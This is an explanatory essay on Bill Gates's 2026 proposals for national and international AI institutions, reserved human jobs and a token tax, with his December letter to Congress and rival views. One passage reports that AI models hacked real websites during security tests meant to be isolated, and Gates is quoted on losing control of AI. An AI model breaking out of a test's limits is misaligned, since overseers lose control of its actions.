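# Bill Gates's August 2026 proposal for new national and international institutions to manage the AI transition

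## The August 2026 essay and its three proposals

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft and chair of the Gates Foundation, published *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (2026) on his website, Gates Notes, on 26 August 2026. Its longer headline is "The turbulent AI era is here. The choices we make now are critical." The essay is 5,784 words long, according to a Wall Street Journal count reported by GeekWire. It is about the AI transition, the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) and robots take over a large share of the work people are now paid for. Gates expects that period to be among the most turbulent in human history even if things go well. He sees no plan for it anywhere, and he wants new national and international public institutions in place before the worst of the disruption arrives.

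The essay also appeared in two shorter versions. Gates's *High tech leader demands restraints on AI* is an abridged guest column, and his *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026) consists of long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed on 31 August. Gates also gave interviews, in which he was blunter than in print. The New York Times interviewed him for an hour the week before publication, and the conversation also ran as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026). Axios, GeekWire and Semafor also interviewed him. In the essay, he writes that AI will be either a great equaliser or a terrible source of injustice. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026), he was more pessimistic, seeing "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course.

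### Risks and benefits

Gates names three risks, the first of which is lasting job loss. American unemployment reached roughly 25 per cent in 1933 and eventually fell as demand and investment returned. Gates thinks AI may not push unemployment that high, but he expects that many of the jobs it eliminates will not return when the economy recovers, with entry-level and mid-level work most exposed.

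The second risk is that AI lets people with little skill or money cause serious harm, from fraud and cyberattacks to new diseases. The same tools would give governments cheaper surveillance and weapons that kill without a human decision. Gates adds, more briefly, that AI systems sometimes act in ways their designers did not intend. Last, he worries about children and relationships, because a companion program that is always available and never gets angry may keep a child from learning how to get on with people.

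Gates also expects large benefits. Small hospitals without specialists could catch strokes and heart attacks in time. Farmers in poor countries could get better advice on weather, seeds and soil than the richest farmers get today, and he expects AI to affect agriculture faster than other sectors in those countries. He also foresees simpler applications for public benefits, more individual teaching, and quicker research on energy and disease. Gates told GeekWire that AI should do more good than harm in the poorest countries, where doctors and teachers are scarce, and that the job losses will hit rich countries first.

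### The three proposals

Gates's first proposal, which he calls the highest priority, is to create new institutions. Each country would set up a national body to coordinate AI policy, with the power to set priorities across ministries or agencies. He also wants an international AI body, because even countries that manage AI well at home "will still be exposed to risks that cross borders", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bill Gates calls for creation of global body*. The international body would borrow from nuclear weapons inspections, international aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer.

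Neither of these is quite a regulator, which holds legal power over a defined industry. A national aviation authority, for example, writes safety rules for airlines, inspects them and can ground an aircraft that fails. A coordinating body decides which government ministries act on a problem and in what order, but it usually cannot fine a company or take a product off the market. A treaty organisation has only the powers that states give it in a signed agreement, and it cannot bind a country that stays out.

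Gates's proposed national body sounds like a coordinating body, and his international one would most likely be a treaty organisation. But some of what he asked for in interviews is work for a regulator. He told GeekWire that monitoring should be mandatory for any AI model that can design new molecules, because someone could use it to engineer a disease. Alexander (2026), in *Notes on Bill Gates' AI manifesto*, a commentary in a newsletter on AI and universities, takes Gates to mean structures with real governing power. The essay's phrase about setting priorities across agencies does not make clear whether the coordinating body would hold that power or leave it to others.

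Gates wants the monitoring to cover free models as well as commercial ones, and he wants a rule that stops a company from copying a model elsewhere and stripping the monitoring out. Companies usually keep frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, on their own computers and sell access, so they can watch what customers do and cut them off. Gates's demands are very demanding for open-weight models, because the developer releases the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, and anyone can download, copy and run it. Nobody can recall the copies afterwards, and users can remove safeguards that the developer built in.

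His second proposal is Human Reserved, his term for work that society keeps for people even when machines could do it. "We'll set aside certain things for only people to do," he writes (quoted in The National, 2026). He compares this to a nature reserve, land that a country could build on but chooses not to. He gives two reasons. First, he thinks some acts should come from a person, such as telling a patient that a disease is incurable, even if a robot could do it. He also mentions the carers who looked after his father through Alzheimer's disease. The second reason is economic, since a 55-year-old who has spent a career in construction cannot easily move to a job in elder care, so society might keep machines out of construction for a while.

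In Axios' *Bill Gates wants to keep some jobs off-limits to AI* (2026), Gates described permanent and temporary forms of reserving jobs for humans, and suggested childcare and jury service as work that clearly suits humans better. Teachers and health workers would keep their roles but use AI to do more.

Gates told Axios that in "a very extreme form" he could imagine reserving 40 per cent of jobs for humans at first, and that he could get no higher. The Next Web's *Bill Gates proposes 'Human Reserved' jobs and a tax on AI tokens* reported the figure as a realistic ceiling, which is more optimistic than his own words. He told GeekWire that to reach it he had worked through schemes with the chatbot Claude that spread the remaining work through shorter days and earlier retirement. Even on his most extreme assumptions, most jobs would stay open to machines, so reserving work could be only part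 of an answer to unemployment.

Gates says he has not worked the idea out. He does not know who should decide which jobs to reserve, what criteria they should use, or how to stop companies from quietly using robots anyway. Trade is another difficulty, because a country that reserves a job may end up importing the same goods from one that lets robots make them. He wants these questions settled in public as part of the transition plan.

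The third proposal is a tax on AI tokens and on robots. A token is a small unit of text, often a word or part of a word. AI companies use tokens to track usage and bill customers (Good Morning America, 2026), so a token tax would work much like a tax on metered electricity. Gates notes that an employer who hires a person pays payroll tax on the wage, while one who buys a robot can usually write off the cost immediately. He also expects income-tax receipts to fall as AI takes jobs (Fortune, 2026), and governments will need money for retraining and a stronger safety net. The tax would raise some of that money and, in his words, slow the rush away from human labour "a little".

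Gates agrees with critics that such a tax is not economically efficient, but answers that a world with so much innovation can tolerate some inefficiency to keep people employed. He would exempt uses that simply make medicine or education cheaper. Those uses would be hard to separate from the rest, because a school and a firm that is cutting staff may buy tokens from the same model at the same price. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejected the tax within days. Alexander still thinks it is the most likely of the three proposals to happen, since voters are anxious about AI and governments are worried about deficits. Gates is less optimistic about the politics. He told Axios that he was talking about a bigger change to the tax system than any in his lifetime, at a time of record polarisation.

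### How Gates's view moved

The tax is the oldest part of the package. Gates first proposed it in a 2017 interview with the news site Quartz, which Morris (2017) summarised in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*. The state taxes the income of a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work, and Gates thought it should tax a robot that does the same work at a similar level. Even then he wanted the money to fund retraining and saw slower automation as a benefit of the tax. He also preferred a tax to banning "some elements" of automation, so Human Reserved, which bars machines from some work, goes beyond his 2017 position.

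For years Gates was much calmer about the dangers of AI. Asked on a podcast in early 2023 whether "strong AI" worried him, he said "there's no threat" (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk says A.I. is 'quite dangerous technology'*). That March, more than 1,000 technologists and computer scientists signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in advanced AI development. Gates opposed the pause, arguing that it would bind only the "good guys", and that if they stopped, hostile actors could get ahead and use AI for things like cyberattacks (Bove, 2023, *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research*). In July he wrote that the future of AI was neither as grim nor as rosy as people made out, and that the risks were real but manageable (quoted in Slashdot, *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'*). As late as February 2024, Fortune (2024) described him as brushing off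 fears of mass unemployment and looking forward to a three-day working week.

By early 2025 Gates had changed his tone on work. In a WIRED interview excerpted in investingLive's *Bill Gates says prior macro-economic analogies don't apply to AI* (2025), he said that people who compared AI to electricity or tractors "don't get it", and that past revolutions turning out well did not mean this one would. Huddleston's *Bill Gates* reports that in February he said on American television that humans would not be needed "for most things" within a decade.

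His annual letter of January 2026, which Pringle (2026) reprinted in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full*, goes about halfway toward the position he took in the August essay. He named two big challenges for the next decade: misuse by bad actors and disruption to the job market. He urged people to use 2026 to prepare. He also suggested an early version of Human Reserved, remarking that society might decide to keep AI out of some areas. But he still called the effect on jobs hard to model, noted that cheaper code might create more demand for code, and described himself as an optimist with footnotes.

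Seven months later he told The New York Times that innovation "may be a net negative". One of the two reasons he gives for the change is Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. Gates says only three technical advances have stunned him: the graphical user interface in 1980, a demonstration in 2022 of what became ChatGPT, and Claude Code this year. Coding is the subject he knows best, and he now considers these systems better at it than he is "in a meaningful sense".

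The other reason is that, as he sees it, the industry has ignored its own warnings. For years, he told GeekWire, people in AI had described certain points at which everyone would stop and think hard before going further:

- AI makes it easier to build a bioweapon
- AI makes it easier to launch a cyberattack
- people become emotionally dependent on machines
- AI wipes out large numbers of jobs
- humans lose control of the technology

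"We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," Gates said. Loss of control was the one he had thought many years away. By late September he was more definite about the first two, saying AI had crossed them early in the year (Constantin, 2026, *'The most dangerous thing'*). The list is Gates's summary of what people in the field used to say, and it includes no measurements. Without a figure for an item such as "large numbers of jobs", no one can say whether the world has passed it.

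His explanation fits some parts of the shift better than others, because he had already given up on comforting historical comparisons by January 2025, well before this year's shock over Claude Code. His urgency, his expectation of a net loss if nobody acts, and his attitude to slowing AI down look new in August 2026. In 2023 he thought a pause would do damage. Now he writes that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he does not expect to see one, and his estimate of the chances has barely changed. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he also urges Congress to address AI as its top priority.

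### His interests

Gates says in the essay that his views on AI "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself", a line that AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) quoted with some sarcasm. He made his fortune at Microsoft, which is now racing to help corporate customers adopt AI. In 2000 a federal court found that the company had repeatedly abused its monopoly during his time there. He left its board in 2020 and presents himself as an insider no longer motivated by profit. In an interview with The New York Times, he conceded that his wealth and his record as an aggressive chief executive might make him a flawed messenger, and he avoided criticising Microsoft or other companies by name.

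He remains close to the industry in other ways. OpenAI's leaders came to his house for the 2022 demonstration, and he says AI and equity will be central to his conversations with the people who build the models. The Gates Foundation promotes uses of AI in Africa, and Breakthrough Energy, a company he founded, plans to use it in developing clean energy. None of this shows that money shaped the proposals. A token tax would raise costs for Microsoft's customers, so it seems unlikely to be meant to protect the fortune he made from the company.

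Gates has acknowledged that his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which he called a "huge mistake," could affect his influence in the debate over AI, according to Tech Brew. Epstein's emails, released early this year, renewed attention to the relationship, and Gates answered questions from a House committee for nearly six hours in June. He has not been accused of wrongdoing, according to GeekWire.

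## Gates's case for preparing early and building new institutions

In the August essay, Gates distinguishes the AI transition from the mechanization of American farming, which people who expect AI to change work gently often cite. He says workers took several generations to move from farms to offices, and the new jobs required human thinking, which no machine of the time could do. AI can now do much of that thinking, so workers who lose their jobs to it cannot count on finding office work.

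He also expects AI to spread faster than earlier machines did. According to Times of Oman's *'The stakes could not be higher'* (2026), he argues in his December open letter to the incoming US Congress that people could adopt AI much faster than they adopted the personal computer, because it runs on hardware they already own, takes instructions in ordinary language and adapts to each user.

### Why workers would have few places to go

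Gates expects AI to reach sales, customer support, software engineering and paralegal work early, then take on tasks that still need trained staff, such as assessing loan applications, analysing data and deciding which patients need care first. Robots are further behind, but he thinks they will compete for some construction and hospitality work by the end of the decade. He gave GeekWire a shorter estimate, guessing that robots able to do physical jobs were "only a couple of years" away.

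In earlier transitions, growing industries could hire people who had lost jobs in shrinking ones. Gates told The New York Times that AI would leave little room for that because it would spread across the whole economy, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. An accounts clerk who lost a job to software might once have tried customer support, but companies are adopting the same software there too. Gates admits that predicting such a break with history is "a hell of a claim". He does expect new jobs, but most of them will require skills that take many years to learn. He makes a partial exception for software engineering, where cheaper code should increase demand for code as long as people remain better at tasks such as design.

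Gates thinks many commentators discount the threat because AI still makes mistakes. Not long ago, for example, models could not count the R's in "strawberry". Researchers are now building models that check their own work. Gates expects the biggest change for workers to come when AI can do a job with almost no errors, because a company can then stop paying someone to supervise it.

If that is right, today's employment figures may give little warning. Suppose an AI system gets one loan application in twenty wrong. The bank still needs a loan officer to check all twenty. If the error rate falls to one in ten thousand, the bank may accept the mistakes and let the officer go. Employment could hold up for years while the software improves and then fall quickly. Gates does not spell this out, but it is a good reason not to take much comfort from stable employment.

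He has been less consistent about how long the change will take. In early 2025 he said that within a decade humans would not be needed for most things. In October 2026 he told the podcast Decoder that the next 20 years would be the turbulent ones, according to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *比尔·盖茨：AI是有史以来最危险的技术* (2026). The two statements are compatible if most of the job losses come early and the adjustment takes longer. But a government could build an institution and correct its mistakes in 20 years, and would have little time for corrections if it had less than ten.

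### Why companies would follow the first adopter

Gates doubts that a company could keep its staff even if it wanted to. Once one company adopts AI or robots and uses the savings to cut its prices, its competitors face heavy pressure to do the same. If established companies hold back, start-ups will enter the market.

Gates gives the example of a worker paid $20 an hour who loses out to a robot that costs $10 an hour. On a building job that needs 1,000 hours of labour, a contractor using robots would spend $10,000 and a contractor using people would spend $20,000. The second contractor would have to absorb the difference, lose the bid or buy robots. A robot tax of $3 an hour would shrink the gap to $7,000, which would slow the switch to robots without stopping it, consistent with the modest effect Gates describes for his tax.

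This is why Gates puts little faith in responsible employers. Each contractor can act sensibly, and even regret the result, while together they cut far more jobs than any of them intended. Only a rule that binds all of them would change the outcome. Without one, he expects market forces to speed up adoption, good jobs to become scarcer and a small group to collect most of the gains.

Price competition alone does not necessarily reduce total employment. If building work gets cheaper, people may order more of it, and customers who save money on a house can spend it elsewhere. Gates accepts this for software. His conclusion holds for the rest of the economy only if machines can also do most of the extra work that lower prices create. His argument about competition therefore depends heavily on his earlier claim that AI can replace human thinking in almost every sector.

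### Why waiting would mean acting in a crisis

Gates thinks the institutions he wants will take years to build, and writes that "we do not have the luxury of moving slowly." He compares the job with the reorganisation of the US government after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That reorganisation was the largest since the Second World War, and its only aim was to improve national security. AI will also affect employment, schools, taxes, energy, elections, public health, policing and finance.

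A government that waited for mass unemployment before starting this work would face falling income-tax receipts just as more people needed retraining and benefits. Public trust would be lower, and some groups would be pushing to stop AI altogether. Gates told Reuters that people protesting against data centres were missing the bigger picture: "Wait until you really screw up the job market." He also points out that the people who most need time to adjust, such as clerks and workers earning $20 an hour, have the least time to do so.

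In the December letter he concedes that the effect on jobs is still small compared with the whole labour market, but adds that "if you wait until the effect is much larger, it will be too late". The effect would also be small now if he were wrong, so the current figures cannot be used to decide whether he is right. His case is better understood as an argument for insurance. A government that prepares for losses that never come wastes some money and effort, but if the losses do come and it has not prepared, millions of people suffer from the delay.

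Early preparation is a form of insurance, which is worth buying only at a reasonable price. The argument for acting early is much stronger for Gates's institutions than for his other two proposals, a tax on AI and a ban on machines in some jobs. Better tracking of the job market is cheap and would be useful even if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology. A coordinating office costs more, but a government can close it. The tax or the ban would raise prices from the first day, even if mass unemployment never arrived.

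The history Gates cites only partly supports his case for preparing early. He argues that only the federal government can respond on the necessary scale, citing how it put millions of people to work in the Great Depression, educated veterans through the G.I. Bill and mobilised trillions of dollars during COVID (Marsano, 2026, *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan*). The Depression and COVID programmes responded to emergencies that had already begun, so they show that Washington can act on a huge scale even when it starts late. The G.I. Bill supports his argument better because Congress passed it in 1944, before most of the veterans came home.

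It is already too late to prepare early for cyberattacks and biological weapons, so Gates is asking governments to catch up. He thinks attackers are gaining new abilities faster than defenders can fix weaknesses, because a model that finds a flaw for a company can find the same flaw for a criminal. On these risks, he can point to events instead of forecasts. Dastin reports that by August, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked real websites during security tests that their developers had meant to keep isolated, incidents Gates called "shocking".

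### Why he thinks there is no plan

Gates's explanation rests partly on how governments divide their work. Labour ministry officials may understand changes in the job market but not the security risks, and competition regulators may understand market power but not how AI affects children. If a company replaced its call-centre staff with AI, for example, labour officials would count the lay-offs, tax officials would notice the missing income tax, and consumer officials would receive the complaints, but none of them would be responsible for connecting the three.

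Gates is glad that some AI companies, which know the technology better than any ministry, are proposing solutions, but he does not want them to lead. Questions about schools, welfare and taxes are outside their expertise, and he thinks that in a democracy "it's not their role to decide these things". He wants elected officials, educators, health workers and community leaders to work out the answers in public. He also sees a role for religious leaders, and praises Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI as a foundation.

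The companies also have strong reasons to hurry. OpenAI began as a non-profit so that it could resist commercial pressure. On Decoder, Gates argued that such an arrangement could work only if there were a single leading AI company. With several competing, none can slow down alone. He also said that nobody had a plan for a verifiable worldwide slowdown, which left compulsory government review as the realistic fallback. Constantin reports that in September he had called it "insane" to let the industry regulate itself. He also rejected the voluntary measures that the White House and industry leaders were developing in August: "Self-regulation on the most dangerous tool ever invented? No, thanks!"

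Unlike the arguments above, which readers can check against public facts, some of Gates's claims about the industry rest on his word alone. He told GeekWire that when people in AI mention possible harms, colleagues tell them they are "hurting our PR while we're trying to raise trillions of dollars". He also said that all the AI leaders he knows are worried, and that he knows "basically everybody but Elon [Musk]". He gave The New York Times much the same account, saying that executives tell one another to keep quiet for the sake of the next trillion dollars.

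Gates meets these people often, so he is in a good position to know. But he names no one who told him this, and the words he attributes to them are his own summary. They have also spoken publicly more than he suggests. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned openly about AI, and Gates complains that Amodei has been attacked for it. By December, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had also published proposals for restrictions and safety standards. Gates says he agrees with their essay and with Amodei's, according to Fried (2026), in *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*.

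The case for new institutions does not depend on the private conversations. If competition forces companies to hurry, they will hurry whether or not their executives are frightened. If Gates reports the conversations fairly, they would explain why politicians have heard so little alarm from the people best placed to raise it.

Gates mentions that Australia, Britain, Norway and China are already acting to protect children online, but he complains that no government has combined such measures into a plan for the whole transition.

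### The national body

Gates gives more detail about the steps that should come before the national body than about the body itself. He says national leaders should regularly bring together economists, technologists, labour experts, business leaders and workers. These groups would identify where existing institutions are failing and "what new authorities may be needed". Countries would also learn from one another.

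Holding the meetings first partly excuses the lack of detail in Gates's design. If the meetings are meant to identify what is missing, it would be odd for him to fix the new body's powers in advance. But this order also creates a difficulty, because he has already concluded that none of today's institutions was designed for a technology like AI and that governments will have to create new ones. Experts looking at the same failures might instead recommend more staff and clearer legal powers for existing agencies. Gates does not say what he would think of that recommendation.

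Gates is clearer that he does not want a government to split responsibility for AI among "multiple bureaucratic fiefdoms". If a health ministry wanted AI in hospitals quickly and a labour ministry wanted time to retrain staff, a body with authority over both could settle the dispute, but one that could only call meetings could not.

### The international body

As a first stage towards the international organisation, Gates wants talks to begin now among the countries that host the leading AI developers and those that control critical parts of the supply chain. That would mean at least the United States and China, along with places such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which make advanced chips or the machines that print them. They would agree on shared norms "before competitive pressure makes it harder for them to cooperate", a worry he also has about contractors and robots.

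A small group makes sense as a starting point, because a few governments could affect most frontier models. But it would leave out nearly all the poor countries whose interests Gates stresses elsewhere in the essay. He does not explain when or how these countries would join.

The organisation would borrow from three systems that do different jobs. Inspectors check what states are doing with nuclear material, aviation rules give airlines common standards, and the ozone agreements phase out harmful chemicals. Gates does not say what he would take from each. An organisation that sent inspectors into data centres would be very different from one that published technical standards, and governments would object to each for different reasons.

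For both bodies, he leaves the main questions of design open:

- **Powers.** He does not say whether the national body could overrule a minister, or whether the international one could inspect a company or block a model.
- **Funding.** The money could come from general taxes, from member states or from the AI companies, which would then be paying for their own oversight.
- **Membership.** He names no countries beyond saying that the United States and China must cooperate to some degree. He does not say who would run the national body.
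- **Voting.** Equal votes would let small states outvote the two countries with the most advanced AI, while vetoes would let either of those two stop any action against itself.
- **Sanctions.** He sets out no penalty for a company that ignores the national body or a country that breaks an international agreement.

Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, has proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Gates told Reuters that this approach was usable but that debating it was "a silly conversation", like choosing a restaurant for a meeting about taxes. He thinks governments must first decide what they would look for in an AI model and what they would do if they found it. A CNN report, reposted on Slashdot as *Bill Gates Proposes Major Limits On AI Development*, quotes him as "kind of shocked"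 that such criteria "are really completely missing".

He has a point, since inspectors need criteria. But in the essay he makes building institutions the highest priority without specifying their criteria or their form. An institution's form also determines who writes its criteria. A body funded and staffed by AI companies would probably draw up a different list of dangers from one that answered to a legislature.

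Gates himself raises a larger doubt. He says it is fair to ask whether global institutions can do this job, since governments move slowly, if at all, and polarisation has made cooperation harder. He treats this as a reason to start early, but it could as easily be a reason to expect failure, and he offers little support for his view beyond his confidence that leaders can be persuaded. He told Reuters that China might agree to restrict dangerous releases if the United States did so first, and that "the whole world would go along with that". At the time, his staff were trying to arrange a November meeting with President Xi Jinping.

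### A rule for models that design molecules

The most concrete rule Gates has offered, in his August interviews, is compulsory monitoring of any AI model, free or paid, that can design new molecules. He told The New York Times that he would happily debate anyone who opposed mandatory reviews of such systems. He told Reuters that countries should do the monitoring and that it would not hinder any company's development.

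His reason is that a few people with access to advanced AI might be able to create a new pathogen. According to Tech Brew, he now thinks the risk of bioterrorism is about 50 times that of a natural pandemic. That is a personal estimate, and it is better evidence of his worry than of the size of the danger. The rule does not depend on it, though, because an engineered disease could kill so many people that even a small chance of one would justify some checking.

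Gates uses "monitoring" and "review" almost interchangeably, but they would work differently. In a review, testers try to get dangerous biological help from a model before its release and report what they find. Monitoring takes place after release, when someone watches how people use the model and steps in if a customer seems to be designing a toxin. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do both. Testers can also review an open-weight model, but nobody can monitor how people use a copy on a private computer.

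By October Gates had begun to answer this. He said on Decoder that regulation should focus on the platforms that host and distribute software, and that highly capable models should undergo compulsory audits. A hosting site is much easier to find than its users, so a government could order it to refuse any model that had not passed an audit. This would not catch copies shared privately or downloaded from a site abroad, but it would make dangerous models harder to get, which may help a good deal against the unskilled attackers who worry Gates most.

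He also argued that ordinary product liability law, under which victims can sue a manufacturer, would be inadequate. After an attack using an open model without safeguards, investigators might never identify the attacker. The law would also apply only after people had died.

The rule needs a more precise trigger. Drug researchers routinely design new molecules, and Gates hopes that AI will speed up the development of medicines and vaccines. Taken literally, his rule would cover both a university's tool for finding antibiotics and a general-purpose model that could help someone build a virus. Regulators would have to separate the two by what the model can do, who has access to it or what it was trained on. Until they do, Gates's assurance that monitoring would hold nobody back is hard to accept, at least for small laboratories without staff to handle an audit.

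### The December letter

On 4 December 2026 Gates published a letter that he calls a bipartisan AI agenda for the first 100 days of the new Congress. Fried notes that Gates rarely asks for specific American laws, since his political work over the past two decades has mostly concerned subjects such as global health. His tone had also hardened slightly. In August he wrote that his feelings about the speed of AI were "more complicated" than his feelings about earlier innovations. In December he wrote that they were "different", and that the problems would be much easier to prevent if the technology were advancing more slowly.

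The seven steps below follow the order in Stan's *Bill Gates wants Congress to vet AI models and favour hiring people* (2026). Many of the details come from Fried and from The News International's *Bill Gates sets out seven priorities for AI policy in US* (2026).

| Step | What Gates asks Congress to do | How he treated it in August |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI in Congress | Use AI to summarise bills, compare versions, analyse budgets and help constituents | Not among his proposals |
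| 2. Public services | Fund pilot projects that can start within 6 to 12 months, evaluate them, and keep human help available | A benefit he hoped for |
| 3. Central federal body | Create one cross-agency body in the executive branch to direct AI policy | A national body, with few details |
| 4. Jobs | Track job losses better, pay for retraining, change taxes to favour employing people, consider reserving some jobs | Token tax, retraining and Human Reserved |
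| 5. Advanced models | Make developers share safety evaluations before release and report incidents; let regulators enforce limits | Mandatory reviews, in interviews |
| 6. Children | Set federal standards for AI companions, require age checks and ban designs meant to replace human relationships | A risk, with no proposal attached |
| 7. Cyber and biological defence | Strengthen defences, replace vulnerable code and build an AI-based early warning system | A risk, with no proposal attached |

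The first two steps partly prepare for the others. Lawmakers who use AI every day should be better at regulating it, and the pilot projects would give voters some of the benefits while Congress works on the harms. Both steps also require little of anyone. In the third step, Gates turns the national body proposed in the August essay into something Congress could vote on.

Gates calls the proposed body a single point of accountability. Several departments and agencies now share responsibility for AI, which he argues makes it difficult to hold any of them to account. The new body would have a clear mandate and the authority to coordinate their work. Its tasks would include setting independent safety benchmarks and recruiting skilled people into government. The benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tests, would let the government check a developer's safety claims without relying on tests the developer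 had chosen.

Reporters differ on how strong the body would be. Times of Oman describes a power to coordinate policy, and Fried a power to direct it across agencies. Marsano lists overseeing regulation among its tasks. A body with the power to direct could order the labour department to publish better figures on job losses, rather than just ask. Gates also asks Congress to let federal regulators enforce restrictions on the most powerful models. He seems to want the central body to set overall policy and regulators to enforce the rules, which is clearer than anything he wrote about the national body in August.

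A body in the executive branch would ordinarily answer to the president. That should help it get its way with other departments, but it would also make it vulnerable to a president who preferred voluntary rules, which Gates was dismayed to see the White House developing in August. Congress could protect the body by writing its duties into law, so that officials had to test models and publish the results whoever was president. Without such duties, a body created by a few lines in a statute might end up doing little more than holding meetings.

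Gates is also more specific about advanced models than he was in August. The evaluations that developers share before release would cover biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. He would ban the release of sufficiently powerful models in any form that lets users remove the safeguards. Since people who download an open-weight model can usually do that, the rule would in practice ban open-weight releases above some level of capability. This goes further than the monitoring of free models he asked for in August, and it avoids the problem of monitoring private computers. The rule's effect would depend on where Congress set the level, and press reports of the letter give no figure.

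Other parts of the August package are vaguer in press accounts of the letter or missing from them. The accounts mention tax rules that favour employing people over automation, but not a tax on tokens. Congress could meet that request by cutting payroll taxes or ending the immediate write-off for robots, without taxing AI use. Human Reserved remains as a request that lawmakers identify work that people should keep, with teaching as Gates's own example. The molecule rule seems to have become part of the wider evaluation of biological risks. The accounts also don't mention the regular meetings of experts and workers, which were supposed to show which new authorities were needed before anyone created them.

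In August Gates wrote of a framework that would take years, but in his December letter he gave Congress 100 days to begin. He does not seem confident that lawmakers will act before they are forced to. At an Axios event just before the letter came out, he predicted that significant cyberattacks would make headlines every week in the coming years, and said he hoped they would get the United States to "wake up". If the government acts only after a series of attacks, it will already be in the crisis mode he warned about in August, at least on security.

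Gates's December proposal keeps only a weaker form of the international AI body. For the period after the first 100 days, he calls for an international framework and for cooperation with China on cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He wants progress by the time President Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027, though China is not a member of the G7. The press accounts do not mention a new organisation, nuclear inspections, aviation or the ozone layer. The choice of recipient may explain this more than Gates's views do, since American presidents negotiate treaties and Congress cannot create a world body by passing a law. Still, in August he wanted work on the international organisation to proceed alongside work on the national bodies, and in December he placed it after them.

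## The rival cases for existing agencies, voluntary testing and slower development

Congress could respond to AI without creating the central body that Gates asked for in December. It could tell existing regulators to use their current powers. It could keep the Trump administration's current policy, under which companies may submit their most powerful models for government testing but need no licence to release them. Or it could concentrate on slowing AI down. Some supporters of these alternatives share nearly all of Gates's fears.

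### Using the agencies that already exist

Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, answered the August essay the same week in GeekWire. He thinks Gates has "the diagnosis right but the prescription mostly wrong". He accepts that young workers are the first to lose jobs to AI, and that AI erodes the wages whose taxes pay for the safety net.

Etzioni's main objection to new institutions is that they would come too late. Gates writes that they will take years to build and that the world must move quickly. "He's right twice, and that's the problem," Etzioni replies. He accepts that an international body modelled on nuclear inspections and aviation rules may work in the long run, but warns that it could become as bureaucratic as the United Nations.

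Several American agencies could act on AI today. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical devices, can rule on AI that diagnoses disease. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, can pursue fraud that people commit with AI. Etzioni also sees no need for a new agency to tell a bank that it cannot refuse someone a mortgage "because a model felt like it", since the banking regulator only has to repeat the point forcefully.

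An existing agency can act quickly because it doesn't need a vote in Congress to explain how an old law covers a new tool. Its staff also already know the industry, and a company that makes medical scanners can deal with the same officials whether or not its latest machine contains AI.

But all of Etzioni's examples concern AI in businesses that an agency already oversees. A model that helps someone design a virus may never be used in a bank or a clinic, and the FDA's power over diagnostic products would not stop its developer from releasing it. Existing agencies would also have difficulty addressing job losses, because a company that replaces its call-centre staff with software usually breaks no rule. Etzioni leaves that problem to Congress. He would drop the token tax and instead tax labour and capital equally, which he thinks Congress could do in its next session. The proceeds would pay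 for retraining and top up the wages of people who take lower-paying jobs.

Gates had already answered this argument in his essay, saying that no existing agency was designed for a technology that affects jobs, security, health, energy and elections all at once. That is true, but it is only weak evidence that new institutions are needed. Electricity affects all of those too, and governments regulate power stations and hospital equipment through different agencies. Gates needs to show that existing agencies leave important problems uncovered, and his best example is biological misuse of a general-purpose model.

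Gates and Etzioni are closer than their language suggests. Etzioni wants to use the regulators we have "while somebody works on the ones we don't", and Gates's plan would not stop the FDA from ruling on diagnostic software in the meantime. They disagree about what should come first. Gates calls new institutions the highest priority, while Etzioni would put the same political effort into taxes, wages and enforcement.

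Etzioni likes part of Human Reserved, agreeing that a person should tell a patient about an incurable disease. Gates also wants to reserve work when the people who do it are unlikely to find other jobs. Etzioni rejects this reason because protecting their jobs makes the service more expensive and saves the jobs only temporarily.

Etzioni thinks the idea of reserving elder care for people overlooks a shortage of workers. Home health and personal care aides in the United States earn a median of $34,900 a year, and official projections show about 765,000 openings annually through 2034. About a third of home care aides are immigrants, and stricter immigration enforcement threatens the supply of workers. Etzioni argues that if the law reserved care for people during a shortage, the families who could pay most would get it. He adds that the carers Gates remembers with his father were there because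 someone could afford them.

Etzioni would rather pay for more aides and use machines when no aide is there. His example is an 85-year-old woman living alone in Washington state, whose AI companion, ElliQ, talks to her about eight times a day and encourages her to drink water and move around. He discloses that he sits on ElliQ's board, so he has an interest in that example, but the figures on pay and vacancies are enough to support his point.

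Gates wrote that he would probably support a credible plan for slowing AI. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who teaches AI governance, offers one in a blog post of quick notes, *Gates joke here, maybe "Bryson at the Gates of Dawning AI"* (Bryson, 2026). She would charge corporations "a fortune" if they fail to make their products governable, maintainable and safe to use.

The effect would depend heavily on the size of the charge. If a company could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, before it had finished testing, a $1 million charge would not change its decision. A $500 million charge would make it much cheaper to finish testing, and no official would have to decide how fast AI in general should advance.

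Bryson's charge could avoid the delay that Gates dislikes in product liability law, since a regulator could penalise a company before anyone gets hurt if the company cannot control its product. But somebody would still have to define "governable" and test for it, which her notes leave open. Her plan therefore has the same gap that Gates finds in other people's plans.

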